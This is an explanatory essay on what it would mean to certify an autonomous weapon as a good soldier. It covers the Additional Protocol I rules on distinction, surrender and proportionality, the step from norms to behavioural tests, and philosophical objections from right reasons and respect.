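# What Makes a Robot Soldier Good, and Which Behavioural Tests It Would Have to Pass

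## The question and the rules of war behind it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It is commonly called a robot soldier when it does work that an army would otherwise give to a combatant, such as guarding a gate or clearing a street. A human in the same post has to obey his army's orders on when to fire and the laws of war, the treaty and customary rules on conduct in armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law. Since the mid-2000s, philosophers, engineers and lawyers have asked what would replace that obedience in a machine, and which tests a machine would have to pass before anyone could call it a good soldier.

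Suppose a machine guards a supply depot at dusk. It has a camera, a thermal sensor and a gun, and no human approves each shot. Eighty metres away, a man walks out of the trees with a rifle in his right hand, stops, and raises his left hand. He may want to surrender, or he may be signalling to others behind him or shading his eyes against the depot's lights. He may also be a farmer who has carried a rifle since the war began and is greeting what he takes for a sentry. What should the machine do, and how could anyone have checked on a test range months earlier that it would do it?

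Existing law goes a long way towards answering the first question. It goes much less far with the second.

### What counts as a robot soldier

A robot soldier can have any shape. According to a November 2026 report by A News, a weapon is autonomous if it starts an attack based on sensor data and a description of targets that people gave it in advance. The person who switches it on may therefore not know which target it will strike, or when, or where. This creates the testing problem, because no human looks at the man with the raised hand before the shot. Any judgement needed at that moment has to be built into the machine or come from the commander's earlier choice of where to post it.

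Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts, and they count a fixed sentry with a swivelling turret as one. They define autonomy as the capacity to operate in the real world without external control for extended periods, at least in some areas of operation, so a machine can be autonomous in one thing and not in another. A Predator drone that steers itself while a pilot fires its missiles is a robot on their definition, but the pilot still does the soldier's work. The same is true of the Talon SWORDS, a small tracked vehicle with a machine gun that the US Army sent to Iraq. An anonymous post, *Robot Soldiers Task Requirements and Ethics* (2011), states that if a soldier must be capable of its own firing decisions, no remote-controlled robot is a robot soldier.

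At the other end, the definition covers some very crude devices. In the U.S. Army's *Seeking the ethical robot*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, lists cruise missiles, Patriot missiles and, by certain definitions, land mines as existing examples of lethal autonomy. A mine does, in a sense, select its victim by the weight of a foot, but it has no way to spare anyone. Asking whether a machine is a good soldier makes sense only in roles where the rules require someone to tell one person from another.

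### The rules that bind a soldier

Most of the rules are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States signed but never ratified it, and India, Israel and Turkey did not sign. The core rules bind those states too, as customary law, though governments argue over details. Nobody seriously disputes that this law covers autonomous weapons, but there is no treaty specific to them. In November 2026, states gave a group of experts two more years to work on one.

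Under Article 49, an "attack" is an act of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so a sentry's shot counts as an attack even if the sentry never leaves its post. The treaty's duties fall on people and states. Article 57, for instance, addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A machine cannot break a treaty, so a robot soldier's "duties" are shorthand for how it must behave if the people who field it are to meet their own.

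**Distinction.** Article 48 requires the warring parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting (Article 51), and in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian (Article 50). Under Article 43, a man is a combatant because he belongs to an armed force, so the rifle at the depot is not enough to make someone a lawful target. A machine that fires on any "person with rifle" therefore follows a different rule from the treaty's.

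**Protection of those hors de combat.** *Hors de combat* means "out of the fight". Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is in the enemy's power, who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or who cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness, provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It is arguable whether a soldier who raises one hand but holds a rifle in the other has "clearly" expressed that intention. But the article also protects anyone who, in the circumstances, *should* be recognised as out of the fight, so an army cannot excuse an attack on the grounds that its sentry's camera was too poor to show the raised hand.

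**Proportionality.** An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. Article 51 bans attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". If the man turns out to be an enemy fighter and a family is sheltering behind him, this rule governs the shot. It concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand, and the treaty gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage.

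**Precautions.** Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must call off or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. The sentry must therefore at least be able to recheck its target and stop an attack.

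Military necessity is closer to a limit than to the general excuse it is often taken for. A force may use the violence it needs for a legitimate military purpose, so long as no rule forbids it. Where the drafters of the protocol wanted necessity to override a protection, they wrote in an exception. Article 54, for example, allows a state to destroy food supplies on its own territory when necessary to hold off an invasion. Article 41 has no such exception. Under its third paragraph, even captors who cannot evacuate their prisoners because of unusual conditions of combat must release them and take feasible precautions for their safety. A machine with no means of taking a prisoner would seem to have no more right than those captors to shoot him.

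Article 35's ban on unnecessary suffering covers weapons and methods "of a nature to cause superfluous injury", so it concerns what the sentry fires more than whom it fires at. *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (Canning and Dabringer, 2010) classifies the ban under collateral damage, which conflates two rules. The ban mainly protects the combatants whom the weapon hits, while proportionality applies to harm to bystanders.

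Rules of engagement are orders from military authority on when and how soldiers may use force in a mission. They can be stricter than the laws of war but never looser. The depot's commander might order sentries to challenge first, or to fire only on people who have fired at them. Under the second order, the sentries may not shoot the man at the tree line, whoever he is, unless he has fired at them.

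Article 36 obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Canning and Dabringer describe the United States' own review, in which military lawyers examine whether the weapon is necessary, whether it can distinguish lawful targets from protected people, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether any treaty or domestic law prohibits it. They add that soldiers can use any lawful weapon unlawfully, and that the rules of engagement are meant to prevent this.

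That division of labour makes sense for a rifle, because the reviewer examines the weapon and the soldier gets the orders. It doesn't work for an autonomous weapon, which chooses the target itself. To decide whether the sentry can lawfully stand guard, a reviewer has to find out how it behaves, and the text of Article 36 gives no method for doing that.

### From a norm to a test

The first difficulty is that each rule is a norm, a general statement of how someone ought to act, while a test requires something more specific. The driving licence is a familiar example of the steps from a norm to a test.

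"Drivers must take care around pedestrians" is a norm. Everyone agrees with it, but two examiners could watch the same driver for an hour and disagree about whether she had followed it. The licensing authority could instead require a driver travelling at no more than 50 km/h on a dry road to stop before the line whenever a pedestrian steps onto a marked crossing at least 30 metres ahead. This requirement specifies what the driver must do and under which conditions, so an observer could show that she failed to do it.

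The numbers in it are invented, but they cannot be arbitrary. At 50 km/h, a car travels nearly 14 metres in the second the driver needs to react. Firm braking, at about 7 metres per second squared, takes roughly another 14, so the car stops in about 28 metres. If the authority had set the limit at 20 metres, every candidate would fail at that speed, however careful, and if it had chosen 100, a very inattentive driver could pass.

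The last step is the behavioural test, which judges a candidate by what she does in a given situation and ignores her motives. In a driving test, for example, the examiner picks a route with crossings and records whether the car stops. The candidate gets the same score whether she cares about pedestrians or only wants the licence.

Each step leaves something out. The requirement doesn't cover wet roads or a child running out from behind a parked van, so a driver could meet it fully and still be dangerous. The test covers even less, because it shows only that the candidate stopped at three crossings with an examiner sitting next to her. We accept this for people because we already know a good deal about them. Someone who brakes for a pedestrian in a raincoat will also brake for one in a carnival costume, so examiners don't need to check. We would need evidence to assume the same of a machine.

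The norm for the sentry is Article 41. A first requirement might be that the machine does not fire on a person in plain view within 100 metres who has dropped his weapon and holds both hands above his head, for as long as he stays that way. Engineers could test that with actors and a harmless laser in place of the gun, and a competent machine might pass every time. Passing would not make a man any safer if he held a rifle in one hand and raised the other. His case needs its own requirement, and somebody has to decide what the right response to him is before writing it.

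### How the question arose

According to *The Quest for Roboethics*, part of the European discussion grew out of ETHICBOTS, an EU project that ran from 2005 to 2008. Its stated aim, on the EU's research database CORDIS, was to study the ethical issues that come up when people live with software agents, work alongside robots or carry bionic implants. Military uses were a minor topic. In *Ethics and Robotics*, a paper that members discussed at several project meetings, Capurro (2007) devotes a one-line question to the military interest in robots and rather more space to who is responsible when a mixed team of humans and robots does something nobody wanted.

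Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher at the University of Naples, co-wrote the project's case studies, published as *Techno-Ethical Case-Studies in Robotics, Bionics, and Related AI Agent Technologies* (Weber, Capurro and colleagues, 2008). His own chapter, *Robot ethics* (2009), approaches the subject from the philosophy of science. It examines what reflection on the methods of robotics contributes to ethical inquiry, and applies models of how robots learn and interact with their environments to questions of autonomy and responsibility. This approach suits the sentry well because "It will spare a man who surrenders" is a prediction about a machine in an environment, and people have to know how good the grounds for that prediction are before they can morally rely on it.

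The American work was more direct, and the armed forces paid for it. Arkin, working for the US Army, aimed for robots that would obey the laws of war and behave more ethically than human soldiers. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, reproduces the summary of his technical report. In it, Arkin says it is too early to tell whether the venture will succeed. The first of the "daunting problems" he lists is turning international protocols and battlefield ethics into a form that a machine can use. *Robot warriors to get a guide to ethics* (2009), which relays an MSNBC story, reports that by May 2009 he had a book coming out and was in the first stages of building an "ethical governor", a component to block unlawful shots.

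Others doubted that this was the right goal. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow asked who could be held responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime. *The Ethically Ideal Autonomous Battlefield Robot as Ethically Ideal Human Soldier* (2008), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, questioned whether a robot should make decisions as an ideal soldier would, given that the robot's survival has no moral worth.

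Lin and colleagues delivered their report to the US Navy's Office of Naval Research in December 2008. They had noticed that the Pentagon's long-range plan for unmanned systems, which ran to 2032, did not contain the word "ethics", while Congress had already ordered that a third of ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. Following Arkin, they proposed aiming for a machine that breaks the laws of war and the rules of engagement less often than human soldiers do, rather than one that is ethically infallible. They call this "a low standard to satisfy", which it may be, given how tired, frightened and vengeful soldiers can be. But testing whether a machine meets it requires knowing how often people and the machine each break these rules in comparable situations.

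The anonymous 2011 post also argues that the claim that robots will do the job better than human soldiers has no clear meaning until someone specifies which behaviour to compare. A good soldier, human or robot, must at least follow humanitarian law, the army's code of ethics if it has one, and the rules of engagement. That leaves open, in the post's words, "which behavioral tests must be passed to qualify as a good robotic soldier".

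Answering that question takes several steps, in order. The first is to decide which kind of goodness is meant, because a machine that follows rules, a machine that outperforms soldiers and a machine with something like a soldier's character would each need different evidence. The second is to write the requirements. Parts of the law are fairly easy to turn into conditions that a sensor can detect, but recognising a civilian or a surrender is much harder, and weighing civilian harm against military advantage may be harder still. The requirements must also include duties that go beyond the law, unless the certifying authority deliberately leaves them out. Engineers can design the tests and decide how to score them only after the requirements are written. The authority must then set a pass mark, which is the highest rate of wrongful attacks (attacks on people or objects the machine had to spare)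 that it will accept, and decide how many trials are needed to measure such a rate. The certificate comes last, and must state the places, times and targets it covers and what would cause the authority to withdraw it.

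## What being good could mean for a robot soldier

Before an authority can certify a robot soldier as good, it has to decide what the machine should be good *as*. Peter Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) explains why by distinguishing two kinds of adjective. "Red" is predicative because a red car is a car and is also red. One person can see that a distant object is red while a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, and together they know it is a red car. "Big" is attributive because it can't be separated from its noun in this way. A big flea is an animal, but it isn't a big animal. Geach argues that "good" is always attributive, so nobody could find out that something is a good car by hearing from one friend that it is good and from another that it is a car.

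The standard therefore changes with the noun, but it isn't a matter of taste. Geach compares it to squaring, where each number has exactly one square even though no single multiplier produces them all. Similarly, people have to know what a hygrometer is for before they can say what a good one would be like, and anyone who knows what a burglar does can call a man a good burglar without approving of him.

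A robot soldier could be judged as a weapon, as a soldier or as a person, and people who worry about such machines often have the last standard in mind. A good weapon hits what its user aims at, works in the rain and doesn't fire by accident. A good soldier handles weapons well, but also refuses unlawful orders and spares prisoners. A good person might decline to fight in the war at all. These standards can conflict over a single shot. If a soldier shoots a man who is surrendering and kills him cleanly at eighty metres, the shot counts in favour of the gun and against the soldier. Geach similarly remarks that a tennis stroke is a human act, but being a good stroke does not make it a good human act.

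He admits that working out what "good man" means from what "man" means is much harder than doing the same for "hygrometer", though he thinks it possible. "Soldier" seems to fall in between. An army can say what its soldiers are for, and treaties and regulations specify much of how they must behave, so a certifier can partly define "good soldier" without first deciding what makes a human life good.

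Geach's critics deny that "good" and "bad" always depend on a noun for their meaning. They point out that a person can think a nuclear missile evil without thinking it defective as a missile. Geach might answer that the evil lies in the act of building or launching it. On either account, certifying a machine as a good one of its kind does not settle whether anyone should field machines of that kind.

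### Three things an authority could certify

The least ambitious certificate covers a reliable and lawful weapon, meaning one that does what its operators intend under stated conditions and that they can legally use under those conditions. The benchmark is other weapons. For example, *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA), counts an autonomous weapon as technologically sophisticated if it follows the laws of war as well as the average system with a human in the loop, such as a drone.

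Even reliability takes more than one number to express. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* faults critics of these weapons for treating it as a simple measure. As an invented example, suppose the sentry recognises 99% of fighters as fighters and 99% of civilians as civilians. If 500 of the next 1,000 people to approach the depot are fighters, it will label 495 fighters and 5 civilians as targets, so 99% of its targets are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 are fighters, the same machine will label about 10 fighters and about 10 civilians as targets, so half its targets are wrong.

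A more demanding certificate covers whether the machine behaves like a good soldier. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes the profession of arms as expertise in the ethical application of force on behalf of society, with a long grounding in human judgement and moral responsibility. A certificate of conduct covers only the outward part of this, which is that the machine does what such a professional would do in the situations specified. This still requires much more than being lawful as a weapon. An army can lawfully use a crude weapon by keeping it away from villages, because the commander supplies the care that the weapon lacks, but a good soldier must also be safe to have around civilians.

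A robot soldier could be better than the average human soldier without being good. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* agrees with Arkin that a machine need only outperform the average soldier. It cites a US Army medical survey from the Iraq war and calls the number of war crimes that troops admitted or had seen "staggering". If that is right, outperforming the average may be a reason to replace some soldiers with machines, but it is too low a standard to show that the machines are good soldiers.

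The most ambitious certificate would state that the machine is a moral agent. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins list what a being needs to have duties. It must act intentionally, be free to act or refrain, understand how its actions affect others, and form and carry out intentions in response to reasons. It must also be morally mature, which includes controlling its impulses, having important interests of its own, and appreciating the rights and duties that bear on those interests and on other people's. Finally, it must be able to judge when to refrain even from something it has a right to do. For example, a landlord may put off evicting a tenant who is behind on rent because of a serious illness.

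Harmless behaviour does not establish any of this. Skerker et al. observe that a comatose person violates nobody's rights but has no duties. A small boy may refrain from hitting his brother only because he fears the consequences, and an observer who only counted blows could not tell him from a morally mature boy.

### Moor's four grades

In 2006 James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, proposed four grades of ethical agent. These grades help show what an authority would commit itself to by issuing each certificate.

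- **Ethical-impact agents** are machines whose operation has ethical consequences, whatever their makers intended. A land mine qualifies.
- **Implicit ethical agents** behave acceptably because their designers built the constraint in. Moor's examples include cash machines and autopilots. A sentry with a metal stop that keeps its gun from swinging towards the village would be another.
- **Explicit ethical agents** represent ethical categories or principles and work out from them what to do. Arkin's ethical governor, with its encoded rules, belongs here.
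- **Full ethical agents** make ethical judgements and can justify them. Moor associates this grade with consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts that are about something) and free will, and his example is a normal adult human.

A reliable and lawful weapon need only be an implicit agent, while a certificate of moral agency would require a full one. Moor's scale describes how behaviour comes about, not how good it is, so a machine that behaves like a good soldier could belong to more than one grade. Built-in constraints might be enough in a narrow post, but a machine that meets situations nobody listed in advance will probably need something closer to explicit reasoning. An explicit agent with badly chosen rules could still easily kill more people wrongly than a sentry with a well-placed metal stop, and an examiner may be unable to tell from the outside which design produced a given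 decision.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, doubts that the lower grades have anything to do with ethics, which he calls "a realm of meanings". Whether an intentional killing is murder depends on whether there is a war, whether killer and victim are both combatants, whether the killer acted in self-defence, and, for an execution, whether a fair trial came first. It is harder still to say why murder is a great evil, which in his view depends on a network of moral and emotional responses. He thinks the idea that a programmed machine could behave ethically without being a full moral agent makes sense only to a behaviourist, someone who takes behaviour to be all there is to a mind.

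Sparrow's point is a good reason not to call the machine ethical. It is a weaker objection to certifying the machine's conduct, since that doesn't imply that the machine understands murder. But it does affect how far anyone can trust test results. A machine that lacks the concepts that guide a soldier may act as he would in every case on the test range, then act quite differently in the next case it meets.

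### What rules, consequences and character would ask of a test

An authority that chooses to judge a robot soldier by its conduct still has to say which conduct is good, and it would look for different things depending on which of the main ethical traditions it followed.

On a rule-based view, the machine must never perform a forbidden act. One clear violation would be enough to fail it, but no number of clean runs would prove that it never breaks the rules. Behaviour reveals most breaches, but some rules depend on what the attacker was aiming at. If a burst of fire kills a fighter and the farmer next to him, the farmer's death counts as incidental or as murder depending on whom the attack was meant for. A court has to infer this when the attacker is human, but an examiner can test a machine by moving the farmer twenty metres away, running the scene again and seeing where the gun points.

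Rule-based views also don't judge a soldier by averages. Sparrow argues that a soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by showing that others kill three. He suggests that the standard for protecting the innocent may be perfection. His example works because the killings are deliberate or negligent. It is less clear that a soldier who makes every feasible check and is still mistaken has failed to meet any standard, since the law requires feasible precautions. With machines, it is hard to decide who was negligent when an army fields one that it knows will be wrong once in ten thousand times.

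A consequentialist would ask which machine leads to less harm overall. Suppose two sentries each handle 1,000 encounters. Sentry A wrongly kills two people and lets past raiders who kill nine villagers. Sentry B wrongly kills five people but stops all the raiders. The consequentialist prefers B because five people die rather than eleven. Under a rule against wrongful killing, both machines have failed, and B has failed more often.

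The count should also include soldiers. The Blog of the APA essay argues that a state must not expose its troops to unnecessary risk, whether of death or of moral or psychological harm. On this view, the state must deploy autonomous weapons if they are the only feasible way to lower that risk and they comply with the law as well as drones do. But Sparrow thinks robotic weapons in general make war more likely, because leaders are more willing to use force when they expect none of their own soldiers to die. A machine could then do less harm in each encounter while total deaths rose, and no test of a single machine would reveal the increase.

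Character is the hardest of the three to test. A virtue such as courage, mercy or honour is a settled disposition to act well and, on the usual account, to do so for the right reasons and with the right feelings. One good act is weak evidence of such a disposition, so an examiner would want to see the same behaviour in many settings, including ones where acting badly would bring an advantage and nobody seems to be watching.

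A soldier is brave when he faces a danger that he has reason to fear. The robot sentry has nothing to fear, so it cannot be brave in that sense. But Arkin's case for autonomous weapons, as Sparrow reports it, includes the claim that designers can make robots accept more risk to themselves in order to be surer of a target. An examiner can test for this by checking whether the sentry holds its fire for three more seconds to see what a man's left hand is doing, even though he could damage it in that time.

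Mercy is harder to detect in behaviour. *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge, describes it as what allows a human to choose not to kill when killing would be permissible. Engineers could make a machine spare some lawful targets, and a test could confirm that it does so in the right cases, but the test would not show that the machine felt pity. Honour is a little easier to test, since much of it consists in keeping faith when cheating would go unnoticed, and an examiner can stage a fight that the machine could win by falsely signalling surrender.

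A machine's behaviour can show, with varying confidence, whether it breaks rules, how much direct harm it does and how steady its conduct is, but not whether it has the motive or feeling that turns steady conduct into virtue. Armies don't verify motives or feelings in recruits either, though they get some idea of them from months of living with a recruit.

### Whose ethics

The organisation that buys the machine tends to choose among these standards. The Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* discusses a programme to measure how ready autonomous systems are for future tasks "within the context of military operational values". As the newspaper describes it, the programme would score how likely a target is to be a civilian and whether a certain number of civilian deaths would be "worth it" from a military perspective. The article accepts that this could reduce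 mistakes, but argues from just war theory that judgements about civilian immunity and proportionate force require a human being.

Even someone who rejects that objection might ask why military values should settle the matter when most of the risk falls on civilians. One alternative is to ask the civilians what they prefer. Sparrow considers the claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the far more destructive operations of their own army, but he doubts that such a preference amounts to consent. These civilians face a choice between a risk from machines and a greater risk from soldiers, and may have done nothing to bring on either. Preferring the machines may well be rational, but a choice made under that threat does not give the attacker permission to go ahead.

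Still, the preference is evidence of what the people at risk want from whichever force arrives. Treaty and customary law can serve as a common minimum because states that disagree about much else have accepted it. Above that minimum, an authority has to take sides, and an honest one would state on the certificate which code it applied, whether that was one army's code of honour or a standard that several states had agreed.

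### The argument from right reasons

Some philosophers think that none of these tests could make it acceptable for a machine to kill. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser grant for the sake of argument that a machine might one day make moral decisions as well as a human does. They object to using it all the same. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who kills in war, even lawfully, ought to do so for the right reasons, for example because the target is a combatant who threatens others.
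2. Acting for a reason requires certain mental states. On one leading account these are beliefs and desires, and on another the agent must take some fact to count in favour of the act.
3. A machine has no such states.
4. A machine that kills therefore does so for no reason, and so not for the right one.
5. There is therefore a moral objection to letting it kill, however well it chooses its targets.

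Much of the support for step 1 comes from the just war tradition. Skerker and colleagues trace the concern with a soldier's inner attitude to Augustine, who wrote about it in a letter to the general Boniface. The rest comes from imagined cases. In one, a racist joins a just war of defence and keeps every rule, killing only lawful targets, but he kills because he hates the enemy's people. In another, a soldier with no conscience kills the same people without hatred, because harming them carries no weight with him. Most people would be uneasy about an army that knowingly sent either man to the front, and the machine resembles the man without a conscience.

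A certifier cannot test for what is missing here, because the racist and the decent soldier do exactly the same things and so pass the same behavioural tests. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser describe their objection as a strong reason that other considerations could outweigh, for instance if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. The philosopher James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, attributes to them the stronger conclusion that deployment is impermissible even when machines decide as well as humans, and argues that their case for it is unsound.

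One reply is that soldiers' motives vary. People enlist for the pay and fight out of loyalty, fear, boredom or revenge. A machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either, so Skerker and colleagues say the objection "cuts both ways". If most soldiers killed from evil motives, concern about motives would be a reason to welcome machines. This is a notable concession because Purves and Jenkins are among those colleagues. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) similarly argues that machines, because they cannot act for wrong reasons, are preferable to regular troops but not to ideal ones. It adds that even the preference for ideal troops can be challenged if using machines saves human lives.

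This deals with the racist better than with the man who has no conscience, because that man's fault is that he has no moral reasons. But armies do not set out to recruit such men, though a few get through the screening. An army that fielded machines in large numbers would be choosing soldiers without a conscience as a matter of policy. Someone can object to that policy while seeing the few men who get through as a regrettable accident.

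Another reply appeals to the law, which mostly judges conduct. Article 41 protects a man who surrenders, whatever the sentry feels about him, and a soldier who spares him only for fear of a court martial has fully complied. Intent does matter when a court decides whether someone has committed a war crime, but it bears on the person's guilt, not on whether the target was lawful. The reply therefore supports certifying the machine's conduct as lawful, but it doesn't answer the moral argument, because Purves, Jenkins and Strawser never claimed that the machine would break the law.

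Missiles and mines have no reasons either, and armies use both. The objection does not apply to a missile, because a person chose the target and had reasons for doing so. Nor does it apply to an ordinary mine, which explodes when anyone steps on it and so does not choose whom to kill. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser consider a mine with sensors good enough to tell combatants from civilians. Their objection applies to this mine because it would choose whom to kill, and would do so for no reason. They accept that it would still be a moral improvement because it would spare civilians. That seems right, and it suggests that the objection carries fairly little weight compared with saving lives.

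A critic could also reject step 3 and deny that machines must lack reasons. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that robots able to tell combatants from civilians will sometimes make mistakes, and that useful ones will need to interpret human blame and respond to it appropriately. A machine that changed its conduct when someone explained what it had done wrong would be responsive to reasons in at least one sense. Whether that is the sense that matters depends on disputes about consciousness that behavioural tests will not resolve.

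### The argument from respect

Sparrow's objection concerns the people whom the machine attacks. It starts from Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre* (1972), which asks why there should be limits on killing in war at all. Nagel's answer is that anything one person intentionally does to another must be "aimed at him as a subject", in a way that he could recognise. Sparrow builds on this in four steps:

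1. Even in war, an attacker owes his enemy respect as a person.
2. Showing that respect means attending to the facts about him that make him a legitimate target, such as his taking part in the fighting, and so standing in some relationship to him.
3. When an autonomous weapon launches an attack, nobody decides whether this particular person should live or die, so the relationship is missing.
4. The attack therefore disrespects him, however reliably the machine tells fighters from civilians.

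Sparrow himself identifies the weak point, which is that step 3 treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is a tool, then the officer who launched it is the killer, and any relationship is between him and the people killed. He may not know whom he is killing, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. A mine kills whoever treads on it, and when a soldier lays it, who that will be is not yet determined. If soldiers can respect the people they kill with these weapons, it is hard to see why using a robot would prevent it.

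But defenders of autonomous weapons cannot rely too heavily on this comparison. The more they praise a machine for making complex decisions by itself, the less plausible it is that the machine merely carries out an officer's intention. The comparison may also count against mines, which already make many people uneasy.

If the robot is only a tool, Sparrow falls back on the argument that what counts as respect is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating a corpse, for example, causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. Societies may disagree about what counts as mutilation, but they agree that an enemy's body deserves respect. A survey found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, which Sparrow reads as a shared belief that sending a robot to kill a man treats him "like vermin". He thinks this is enough to support a treaty banning such weapons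 as evil in themselves, but concedes that an argument from convention is much weaker than critics of these weapons might like.

Replying to Sparrow in a paper also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), Jenkins and Purves call the line between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". They also suggest that if an army may send soldiers, and machines would cause fewer civilian casualties, sending the machines is consistent with respect. Skerker and colleagues add that Nagel was concerned with how the victim comes to be a target. An attack respects a person if it is directed at them because of something they chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and an accurate machine could select people on that basis. They also point out that poison gas and napalm cause gratuitous suffering, which a robot with an ordinary rifle does not. Sparrow's example of the corpse partly answers this point,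 since it shows that an act can be disrespectful without causing suffering. But it doesn't show that using a robot is disrespectful, and Sparrow relies on the survey for that.

Skerker and colleagues base their own objection on a "martial contract" between soldiers on both sides. Each soldier gives up his right not to be attacked by enemy combatants, in return for their giving up the same right against him. But a person can give up such a right only to someone capable of bearing duties, and Skerker and colleagues think robots are not. An enemy soldier also cannot transfer his permission to attack to a robot, just as letting an accountant see your financial papers does not allow him to send them to another firm. The objection does not apply to a gun, because the soldier chooses its target.

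The contract explains the unease better than Sparrow's appeal to a survey does, but it rests on a disputed doctrine, the moral equality of combatants. This doctrine holds that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill one another, regardless of which side's cause is just. Skerker and colleagues do not try to persuade those who reject it, and they leave open whether such objections outweigh the good that machines might do. The earlier question about tools also applies here. If the depot's commander orders the sentry to fire on anyone who fires at it, and a man does so, one could say that the commander chose the target by describing him in advance.

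Finally, victims have an interest in there being fewer wrongful deaths, and we can give it weight without adding up lives. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) defends killer robots without appeal to total consequences, on the just war view that each person has rights which benefits to others cannot simply cancel. A farmer who lives near the depot can complain on her own behalf if the army posts nervous conscripts there when it has a machine that is less likely to shoot her. Sparrow would reply that a merely statistical ability to spare civilians may fall short of what the army owes her. That may be true, but the conscripts also offer her only a statistical chance of being spared.

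Her complaint concerns the people the machine must not shoot, whereas Sparrow's objection mainly concerns the fighters it may lawfully shoot. Fewer civilian deaths do nothing to make a fighter's death more respectful, so someone who takes both concerns seriously has to weigh them. It is hard to believe that most fighters would rather be killed by a person than a machine if that meant more deaths among their own families, though nobody seems to have asked them.

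### What an authority could still certify

If the objections succeed completely, no machine may decide to kill a person. A behavioural certificate could still be accurate, but it would not justify using the sentry at the depot, just as a purity test would not justify using poison gas. An authority could continue to certify machines that fire only at objects without people in them, such as incoming shells and uncrewed drones. Crewed tanks and ships would not qualify. Sparrow thinks machines may learn to recognise these reliably, but his argument about respect applies to their crews as much as to the man with the rifle. The authority could also certify systems that advise a human who then decides. According to The Strategy Bridge, this preserves respect as long as the human really makes the decision.

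If the objections fail completely, the authority has only conduct left to certify and can proceed to measure it. But their failure would not make any machine good enough. Before making his argument about respect, Sparrow concedes that machines might keep the rules in some restricted settings, but even there he regards recognising people who are out of the fight as a profound difficulty. Nor would the objections' failure make it possible to certify moral agency. Skerker and colleagues imagine a machine that acts exactly as a responsible agent would, and they still deny that it could bear duties. Anyone who disagrees would have to argue about the nature of duty, because both sides already accept that the machine behaves as a responsible agent would.

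The replies seem to leave the objections too weak to forbid every use but strong enough to count. If so, a machine that merely equals a good soldier does not qualify to replace him, because the objections count against the machine and nothing offsets them. It would have to be better by some margin, and the authority would have to defend the size of that margin in public. The authority would still be certifying conduct in a particular role, which it cannot measure until someone has turned the soldier's rules into conditions a machine can check.

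## Writing the laws of war as conditions a machine can check

A military lawyer writing requirements for the depot sentry might begin with this order: "Fire only on a person inside the marked zone who is taking a direct part in hostilities, and only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive." The order follows Articles 51 and 57 fairly closely, and a soldier would understand it, but a programmer could not implement it yet. She could code "inside the marked zone" with little trouble, but "direct part in hostilities" would be much harder, and she would not know how to start on "excessive".

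### Three kinds of terms

"Inside the marked zone" is a measurable term, because a sensor and a map can show whether a person is there. Someone still has to decide how the sentry should treat people near the boundary. If its estimate of a person's position can be wrong by three metres, the requirement could treat anyone within three metres of the boundary as outside the zone. An examiner can then place an actor in that strip and see whether the gun follows him.

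Whether someone is taking a direct part in hostilities depends on context. Suppose a woman carries a crate across a yard while a mortar is shelling the depot. She is arguably taking part if the crate holds shells for the mortar, but not if it holds onions, and the two crates may look identical on camera. Most lawyers would agree on the answer if they had enough facts about the crate and where she is taking it. The programmer usually can't get those facts and has to rely on a sign the sensors can detect, such as "has fired towards the depot in the last ten seconds", which would miss the woman if she were carrying shells.

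Deciding whether harm is "excessive" takes judgement. Two experienced officers could agree on every fact of an attack and still disagree about whether the civilian harm was excessive. Similarly, whether it was "feasible" for the sentry to wait ten more seconds to verify its target depends partly on how much risk an army ought to accept in order to be surer. Anyone putting such a word into a requirement has to replace it with a number or a table, or else leave the decision to a person at the time. A number may be a sensible choice, but whoever sets it makes the judgement before knowing the case.

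It isn't always obvious which kind a term belongs to. "Hospital" seems measurable because hospitals are on maps, but a tent full of wounded people may not be. Even a correct map doesn't show whether a hospital is still protected. Under Article 13 of Additional Protocol I, a civilian hospital can lose its protection if someone uses it to harm the enemy and ignores a warning to stop.

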